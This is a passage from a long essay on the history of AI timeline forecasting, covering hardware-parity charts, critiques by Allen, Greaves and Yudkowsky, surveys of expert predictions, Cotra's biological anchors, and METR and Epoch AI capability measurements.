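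This matters because the charts assume that someone will use the hardware for AI, and people may prefer to spend the money on something else. Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. By then buyers were spending enormous sums on computing for AI, so it was hard to argue that the hardware would go unused. In a second repost, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he asked whether demand would grow fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. He thought AI was slightly more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than to take over the economy, but added that no one could be sure.

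### The complexity brake

The best-known version of the software objection came in October 2011, when Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that reaching a detailed understanding by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, would require science to accelerate massively.

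Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow rather than accelerate. In a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. In their view, evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer, so learning how one structure works may reveal little about the next.

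The brake works like the unknown d in Yudkowsky's series, the factor by which each improvement is harder than the last. Better scanners and computers speed up neuroscience, but if the remaining questions get harder at the same rate, the field moves no faster than before. Allen and Greaves had no measurement of that rate, and Kurzweil had none of how fast understanding grows. But Allen and Greaves could point to the history of neuroscience, in which decades of better instruments had not yet produced a theory of how the brain thinks.

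Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. He defended progress in software with an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which was 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. The algorithms therefore doubled in efficiency roughly once a year, while the hardware doubled in speed every 18 months.

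The example is good evidence against Lanier, since software for this task improved even faster than the machines. It is less relevant to Allen and Greaves's point. Everyone working on the planning problem knew what a correct answer was and already had a program that would eventually find it. In 2011 nobody had a program that would become a human-level AI if it ran for 82 years, so researchers had no such program to make 43,000 times more efficient.

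Kurzweil also used the genome's size to answer the claim about the brain's structures. Describing every connection separately would take at least a hundred trillion bytes, a million times as much as he thought the compressed genome holds. He argued that the genome therefore can't contain a separate design for every circuit, so the brain must build most of its connections by repeating patterns and adjusting them through experience. Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1998, noting that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the links of each of its hundred thousand neurons, but a human's is far too small to do the same for a hundred billion.

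Kurzweil had the stronger argument here. The genome's small size suggests, as Bostrom had argued, that engineers might need to design only a learning system and could leave the rest to training, even if the adult brain is hard to understand. Allen and Greaves's own list includes building something equivalent from scratch. Deep learning researchers later took that route, and a complexity brake in neuroscience did not stop them.

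### Running a mind and producing one

The old charts left out the computing power that a learning system needs before it can do anything useful. The brain estimate is the rate of computation for a finished mind at work, whereas training compute is the total number of operations needed to produce that mind.

Moravec distinguished the computing power needed to train a program from the power needed to run it. In his 1998 paper he noted that text and speech programs took months or years to train, but that each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. He expected the same for robots. Big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would process large sets of examples under human supervision and copy the results into robots with modest processors. But his chart marked only the power of the robot's processor.

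A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a mind needs 10^14 operations per second, and that a program can learn as efficiently as a person, who takes about 20 years to become a capable adult. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so the total is:

10^14 operations per second × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds = 6.3 × 10^22 operations

A program may learn much less efficiently than a child, so the last column of the table assumes it needs 1,000 times as much computing.

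| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train, human efficiency | Time to train, 1,000 times as much computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 machine at the crossing date | 10^14 | 20 years | 20,000 years |
| Blue Gene/L | 2.6 × 10^14 | 7.7 years | 7,700 years |
| Moravec's factory computer | 10^17 | 7 days | 20 years |

If IBM had given all of Blue Gene/L to an AI project in October 2005, and the researchers had started that day with a perfect program that learned as well as a child, the program would have reached adulthood in mid-2013. A failed first attempt would have delayed this by years. On these assumptions, the lack of human-level AI by 2008, or even 2012, is not evidence against Moravec's brain estimate.

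The thousandfold penalty is only an illustration, but programs often need far more practice than people. Rathi mentions that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, played itself over five million times. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. However, a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the calculation does not account for that advantage.

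Training also undermines Moravec's main reason for waiting for a $1,000 machine, that a supercomputer was too valuable to use for imitating one person. A program trained on a supercomputer can be copied. If training took the whole life of a $100 million machine and a million customers each bought a copy, the machine would cost $100 per customer. A company might pay for the training long before ordinary buyers could afford to do it themselves.

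The $1,000 crossing date is therefore a better guide to when many people could run a human-level AI than to when the first one would appear. The date of the first one depends on the largest budget anyone will commit and the total computing needed for training. In 2005 nobody had a good estimate of that total, and each tenfold increase in it added five years to the wait, assuming a fixed budget and a doubling of computing power per dollar every 18 months. Forecasters later built their charts around training compute, once they had large trained systems to measure.

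## How forecasters turned away from the curves, 2000 to 2017

Most AI researchers were never enthusiastic about the charts. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Only 27% expected it within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Only three of the published forecasts he examined come from the years between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate the growth of computing power until it matches an estimate of the brain's.

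Many of the forecasts that followed came from a close-knit group of futurists who argued about the singularity on email lists in the 1990s. One of them, Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The group continued to take superintelligence seriously, but came to put much less trust in computing curves for predicting when it would arrive.

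### Yudkowsky's three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He credited Kurzweil with accelerating change. In its strong form, this is the idea that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. He credited Vinge with the event horizon, the idea that nobody can predict what happens after minds smarter than ours exist. He credited Good and himself with the intelligence explosion, which he thought need not follow a smooth curve.

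Yudkowsky thought that mild versions of the three ideas support one another but that the strong versions conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that progress will continue on its old schedule after machines take over the research from humans. Kurzweil's forecasts have this problem, because his formula for the price of computing includes no change of pace at that point.

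Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is k, one improvement leads to a total of:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), for k less than 1

If each improvement leads to an average of k more, the total, counting the first, is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is greater than 1, the total grows until it reaches a physical limit. Yudkowsky's 1996 series used Moore's law to set the length of each step, but the 2007 version doesn't specify how long a step takes. The value of k determines whether an explosion happens once machines can do the work, but not when they will be able to do it.

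Someone could therefore stop relying on the price curve and still worry about superintelligence. The essay is good evidence that Yudkowsky had changed his argument by 2007, but weaker evidence about his dates, because he did not mention his old forecast date of 2021. It was 2021 before he published his full case against predicting when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains.

Yudkowsky also had a reputation to protect. He listed a fourth meaning of the singularity, "apocalyptism", for readers who had picked up none of the three theses and dismissed the subject as geek religion. The introduction to Scientific American's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* did compare his views about machines to a prominent geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus. The interviewer found both preposterous in smart people.

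Bostrom made a similar break in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote about an "intelligence explosion" instead of a "singularity" because people used the latter word in too many senses and it had picked up utopian associations. He observed that forecasters had kept placing human-level AI about twenty years away. In 1998 he had argued for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century, but in the book he reported surveys of experts and thought their answers gave too little probability to late dates. Most of the book is about what a superintelligence might do and how people could control it, questions that matter whenever it arrives.

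### Ninety-five dated predictions

Some data supported Bostrom's remark about receding dates. The Singularity Institute had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for published AI predictions, and they found 257 made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested how consistent the dates were. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute, reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

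The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Forecasters most commonly predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the author's expected death.

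Armstrong and Sotala also criticized hardware-parity charts directly. They distinguished progress by "grind", where enough work and money reliably produce a result, from progress that depends on insight. Engineers' combined effort makes the price of computing fairly predictable, but nobody can predict when a new idea will come. An argument from Moore's law to AI therefore works only if its author has shown that no new insights are necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that authors often skipped this step. They cited Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example. That is a little harsh, since Bostrom had written at length about getting the software from neuroscience, though he guessed when the neuroscience would be ready.

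Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. They had reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts chose a date 16 to 25 years away. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they seem to have used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model, an argument or something else. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and others appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

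Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the author's field. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) work specifically on machines with human-like breadth.

| Group | AI expected in 10–25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

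The groups clearly differ, although some are very small. People who worked on general AI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it within 10 to 25 years. They may know more about it, or they may have entered the field because they were optimists.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern as the rest, and suspected that newer forecasts shared the old errors. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failed predictions were bound to be short ones, whatever method had produced them. A forecast made in 1985, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it had allowed less than 27 years.

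A cleaned version of the data gives firmer evidence that the predicted date kept receding. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates and survey summaries and adds some missing predictions, leaving 65. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, and the correlation between the year of a forecast and the predicted wait was only 0.13. If forecasters had kept to a fixed date, the wait would have shrunk by a year every year. Moravec's own forecasts followed the same pattern, with a wait of 20 to 30 years in 2000 and about 30 in 2011.

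It is doubtful how far this pattern applies to forecasters in general, because much of the collection came from a few sources, some connected to the people who compiled it. Muehlhauser counted 5 forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by the 1990s futurists and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70% of the 65 forecasts. The people who searched for the forecasts worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser thought that people from the machine-learning community might have found a fairly different set, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern.

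### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil had published enough short-term predictions for others to check. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 13 as essentially correct. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, October 2010) reviews his record in much more detail. His later total was 127 correct out of 147.

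Armstrong arranged an independent check. He divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the eighteen people who volunteered, nine returned ratings, 531 in total. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) also reports the results of a parallel exercise on the volunteering site Youtopia, where people could choose which statements to rate. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the test with 34 assessors and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarises that round.

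| Scorer | Predictions for | Statements | Correct or mostly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 43% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

Wording explains a good part of the gap. Kurzweil wrote that people would "routinely" do something or that "most" devices would have some feature, and each reader has to decide how often counts as "routinely". Armstrong told volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt, in instructions he reproduced in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*. A statement counted as true only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have used it to their advantage. He was lenient about timing, though, and accepted anything that had come true by 2011.

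Scorers also disagreed about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil and Armstrong did not agree on how many predictions for 2009 the book contains. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. That scores the passage at 50%, although the bold claim failed and the correct one hardly needed making. Counting statements separately can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth that fails, a strict scorer records four errors and a generous one records only one.

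The scores also depended on who did the scoring. Volunteers may not have known about products already on sale, while Kurzweil may have thought some technologies were more widespread than they were. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp, a writer at *Forbes*, judged most of the 2009 predictions wrong. In the 2019 round, all the assessors agreed on only five of the 105 statements, and they rated all five false.

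Nobody had scored a rival forecaster by the same rules, so there was no standard for judging whether 43% was good. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called the result impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They thought it supported Kurzweil's model of exponential trends in computing. They trusted his personal judgement less, because the scores he gave his own predictions showed that he made poor use of feedback. They also rejected his law of accelerating returns as a theory of biological evolution, since a meteor or a plague could easily have shifted the dates of the events it was meant to explain.

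These scores are a weak test of the hardware-parity chart because most of the statements concern products and habits. A forecaster could be wrong about virtual reality and right about the price of computing. A reader who reviewed the 2019 predictions in 2020 thought Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware, such as chips made from carbon nanotubes, and had done better on software. Several of his predictions about speech recognition and translation had come true only in the previous few years. Critics of the charts had mostly expected the opposite, that hardware would arrive on time and software would fall behind.

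### Surveys and wide ranges

Forecasters who distrusted a single date began to survey many experts and report a spread of probabilities. Good had also given a range in 1959, when he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. The later ranges were much wider. In the survey results that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

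Surveys correct one fault of published forecasts, which come disproportionately from people with something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared the median predicted year in seven surveys or sets of interviews with the median from similar people's public statements. The last column gives a range where the respondents were a mixed group.

| Survey | Mainly asked | Survey median | Public statements |
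|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews | AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 |
| AGI-09 conference | AGI researchers | 2040 | 2033 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | AGI researchers and others | 2050 | 2033–2062 |
| Klein | futurists and others | 2050 | 2030–2062 |
| AI@50 conference | AI researchers and others | 2056 | 2051–2062 |
| Kruel interviews | AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 |
| Bainbridge | others | 2085 | 2062 |

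About half of the surveys gave later dates than the public statements, and AI Impacts put the difference at roughly a decade. But the survey medians span 54 years, including dates in both the 2030s and the 2080s. The order of the rows suggests that the date depended on who was asked, since surveys of AGI researchers gave earlier dates than surveys of outsiders.

Even a single group of experts gives very different answers to slightly different questions. In 2017 Grace and colleagues published a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined answers put the 50% point 122 years away. The second event should come no later than the first, since a machine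 that can do every task can do every job, yet the change of wording moved the date back by 77 years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 10^15 to move a forecast that far.

Armstrong and Sotala had already explained why such answers might be poor. They summarised research on expert judgement, which finds that people become good at tasks that they repeat often and that give them quick feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, learn the next day whether they were right. Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, and most experts will not find out how good their forecasts were in time to improve. Asking more experts averages out individual quirks but does not remove a mistake they all share.

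A survey also leaves out the reasoning behind each answer. A respondent who answers 2040 may have thought carefully about software, or may have remembered one of Kurzweil's charts. A critic of a hardware-parity chart can at least see its inputs and dispute them. Armstrong and Sotala recommended explicit models for much the same reason, but they criticized forecasters who never showed that "grind", meaning steady work without new insights, would be enough.

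### Stated reasons and later explanations

Yudkowsky's objection to the curves in 2007 concerned the kind of process an intelligence explosion would be, while Armstrong and Sotala's objections in 2012 concerned software and human judgement. None of these depended on the price of chips. Eight years after clock speeds stalled, Armstrong and Sotala still called Moore's law "a wildly successful prediction" and thought only economic collapse or some other catastrophe was likely to have broken it. Moravec, however, did mention slower cost reductions when he put his date back.

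Kurzweil's poor prediction scores cannot have caused much of the change either, since Armstrong collected them years after Yudkowsky's essay. Armstrong and his colleagues even counted the scores in favour of the computing trend. Bostrom's postscripts of 2005 and 2008 are better evidence that events changed a forecaster's mind, because in them he saw no breakthrough despite faster machines.

Muehlhauser found only one period, from 1956 to 1973, when AI researchers promised human-level machines. This counts against another common explanation, that people reasonably stopped listening because such promises had been made again and again. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Senior researchers warned that expectations were too high, and they coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height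 of the boom.

Records of some of the best-known early promises are also unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, such as the wrong first name for Alan Turing. Good's forecasts are better documented. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

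The early optimists were wrong, but most of them had not based their forecasts on price curves. Some thought a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and others thought psychologists would soon explain how people think. Their failure is a good reason to distrust confident dates in general, but it is much weaker evidence about whether computing power determines how fast AI advances.

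### Forecasters who kept the curves

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher in Switzerland, kept looking for exponential patterns. In papers of 2006 and 2007 he placed the major events of human history about 80 years (one lifetime), 160, 320 and 640 years before a point he called Omega, and so on back to about 40,000 years. Each gap between events is half as long as the one before, and the gaps shrink to nothing around 2040. He raised the doubt that people may simply record the recent past in finer detail, which also applies to Kurzweil's milestone chart. Armstrong and Sotala complained that a reader must study the paper closely to find out what would count as an Omega point.

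Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general AI who had worked at the same Swiss institute, relied on something closer to Moravec's curve. In 2012 he still found Solomonoff's argument, based on ever faster computers, compelling.

Shane Legg, Hutter's former doctoral student, used a computing trend but gave a wide range of dates. In a blog post at the end of 2009, he considered how fast supercomputers were growing in power and how much neuroscientists had learned about the way the brain works. He settled on a skewed distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and a mean of 2028. When Kruel interviewed him in 2011, he gave a 10% chance of it by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

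Legg's forecast avoided the false precision of a crossing date, but like Moravec and Bostrom, he still had to judge for himself how quickly the software would follow. He left his estimate unchanged at the end of 2011. By then he had co-founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI, and could hire people to work on the software.

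## New charts of AI progress, 2018 to 2026

When Legg wrote his forecast in 2009, he had a century of data on computer prices but almost none on AI systems. Deep learning began to supply some. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI plotted the amount of computation used to train well-known systems. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose more than 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. If budgets had stayed fixed and computing power per dollar had doubled every two years, it would have risen about sixfold.

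Most of the growth therefore came from spending, which cannot grow faster than the economy for long. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated slower growth over a longer period, a factor of four to five a year since 2010, or a doubling every five to six months. Cheaper chips account for a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so developers have to make up the remaining factor of three by buying more chips or running them for longer. If that factor of three comes entirely from spending, a $100 million budget becomes $100 billion in a little over six years.

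The chart has also become hard to draw because the leading companies no longer publish the figures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though they stressed that their uncertainty was extremely wide. AI systems improved a great deal during 2025, so if the guess is right, the size of the largest run was a poor guide to progress that year.

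### Biological anchors

A chart of training compute doesn't show how much compute human-level AI would need. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed several possible thresholds in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She began with Carlsmith's brain estimate of about 10^15 operations per second and assumed that a program would probably need about ten times as many. She then estimated how much practice it would need:

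training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the program performs for each second it runs. H is the number of seconds of experience it must process before it gets feedback on whether it did well. N is the number of these feedback rounds it needs.

In an invented example, F is 10^16 and N is 10^14. Training takes 10^30 operations if the program gets feedback every second, and almost 10^35 if it has to work for a day before learning the result. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth, so Cotra spread her probability over six possible requirements.

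| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short lessons | feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium lessons | feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long lessons | feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | a program with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
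| Evolution | the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The lifetime figure is 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10^24 operations. The evolution figure is about 10^41, which is 56 doublings higher.

Cotra turned a requirement into a date by estimating when a developer could pay for it. She assumed that computing power per dollar would double every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that the largest budget would start at about $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the economy. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the three rates add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. At that rate, closing the hundred-thousandfold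 gap between lessons of a second and lessons of a day would take about 13 years, compared with 42 years through falling chip prices alone.

Cotra's forecast addresses most of the gaps in a hardware-parity chart. It estimates the computing power needed to produce a mind, rather than to run one, includes a separate rate of software progress, and assumes the budget of a large developer. It also gives a probability distribution over dates. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

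Cotra's method still depends on the brain estimate and on the assumption that a big enough network, given enough practice, will learn what people can do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the raw lifetime figure, and GPT-4 was not transformative in Cotra's sense. Much the same happened when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children, so GPT-4 did not undermine her forecast, but it also shows how hard it would be for passing any single estimate to count against the method.

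### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that the repairs left the main fault in place. In 2021 he published an invented conversation in which he argues with Moravec in 1988 and with Open Philanthropy more than thirty years later. He accepts Moravec's price curve and rejects the date. In his account the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power is available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI becomes possible at the first time t when:

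C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

C is the available computing power, K is the level of knowledge, and R is the computing power that someone with that knowledge would need. Moravec had measured C, but for R he used the computing power of the brain at every level of knowledge.

Yudkowsky saw no reason for AI to need the same amount of computation as a brain, because brains and chips use computation so differently. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so a brain recognises a face in about a hundred sequential steps, with billions of cells working in parallel. A chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take neurons a huge number of operations should take chips far fewer. He was confident that someone who understood minds well could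 build one that used fewer operations than a brain, while someone who understood little might need vastly more. He therefore saw no special significance in the year when computers match the brain's computing power.

He made the point more simply with the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with that much power.

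Yudkowsky's version of Moravec predicts strong AI for around 2010, a prediction the real Moravec did not make in *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky's argument would apply equally to 2028. It weakens Moravec's way of estimating R less than it weakens methods that count synapses, because working vision programs already reflect how computers handle vision. For the rest of the brain, the objection applies in full.

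Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered that he used Cotra's report to set a rough limit, not to pick a year. If developers will be able to afford a very wasteful way of training transformative AI by some date, they will probably have found a cheaper way before then. Yudkowsky's own view that knowledge lowers the computing power required supports this reading. But Karnofsky's limit holds only if the wasteful method would work, which is an assumption about software that can't be tested using price curves.

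Researchers had also found that the errors of language models fall in a regular way as training compute grows, so R was not a complete mystery for this type of program. But these errors measure how well a model predicts the next word, and nobody knew how good those predictions would have to be to match a human mind. People had to test the models on tasks to find out what they could do.

### Measuring tasks instead of computers

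METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, drew the best-known chart of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, at which the model succeeds half the time. For o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, it was about 110 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the work is rather than how long the model runs, which is usually much less.

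To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In a simple form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and k sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the chance reaches 80% at a quarter of h, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% becomes three hours at 80% and about seven minutes at 99%.

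The horizon has grown exponentially so far, but the estimated rate depends on the start date. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The next table uses the same calculation as for a crossing date to extend each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which has a horizon of 320 minutes.

| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
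|---|---|---|
| 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

In Moravec's time, too, the latest few years of data gave the fastest rate and the earliest date. The horizontal mark on the chart was then an estimate of the brain's computing power, which was uncertain but at least meant to describe a person. The mark is now a task length, such as a month or a year, which is a round number that the reader picks. Nobody has shown that a system able to do year-long software tasks with a 50% success rate would be a human-level AI.

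METR tests whether AI models can do particular tasks, whereas the old charts had to assume that machines with enough computing power could do them. Moravec could say that a computer was as fast as a mouse's brain, but he could not show that it would do anything a mouse does. If a model has a horizon of two hours, it has done tasks that take people about that long, so its makers must have had both the hardware and the software. The question of whether the software exists is therefore much less important for current models, but anyone who extends the line still assumes that researchers will keep solving the problems that longer tasks bring.

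### How much depends on the tasks

The units of a price curve, dollars and multiplications, are fairly well defined, even if the curve can be wrong about which machine is typical. METR's time horizons depend on which tasks it includes. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, changed some of the existing ones and tested 14 models again. Although the models had not changed, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released these two models 29 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 188 days by the old estimates and every 148 days by the new ones.

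METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties and considers the new collection an improvement. The 196-day figure stayed the same partly because METR did not retest the three oldest models and used their old values in both series.

The number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. Long tasks matter most for measuring the latest models, so the newest points on the chart depend partly on these estimates.

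As with the earlier charts, it is hard to tell what shape the curve will take. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown and because, as with computer prices, early data cannot show where the curve would level off. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a common view that the line should eventually bend upward instead. The argument is that once a system can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish work that takes weeks, it needs few new skills for work that takes months. The data do not yet settle whether the line is bending upward.

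### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids relying on one collection of tasks by combining many tests. The difficulty is that no single test covers the whole period. Early models fail everything on the hard ones, and recent models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index links them with one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Epoch AI assigns each model a single ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, choosing the values that best match all the published scores together. Scores from a model evaluated on both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is. A series of such models makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with systems that were never evaluated on the same tests.

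The index's scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the score does not mean that it is 13% more able than GPT-5. The index also has no score for humans, so it can show whether progress is speeding up but cannot be used to date when models reach human level without another reference point.

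Epoch AI found that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. He based many of his own forecasts on a rate about halfway between the two, which was too slow because progress continued at the faster rate.

The two charts can give different impressions of the same model. In spring 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stood out on METR's chart, and many readers were alarmed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, replied that the model was not far off the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader index. He also complained that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable work and that METR tests only software tasks.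 On reliability, METR replies in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher success rates. This answers doubts about how fast the horizons are growing, but the 99% horizon could still be a few minutes.

### When the tests run out

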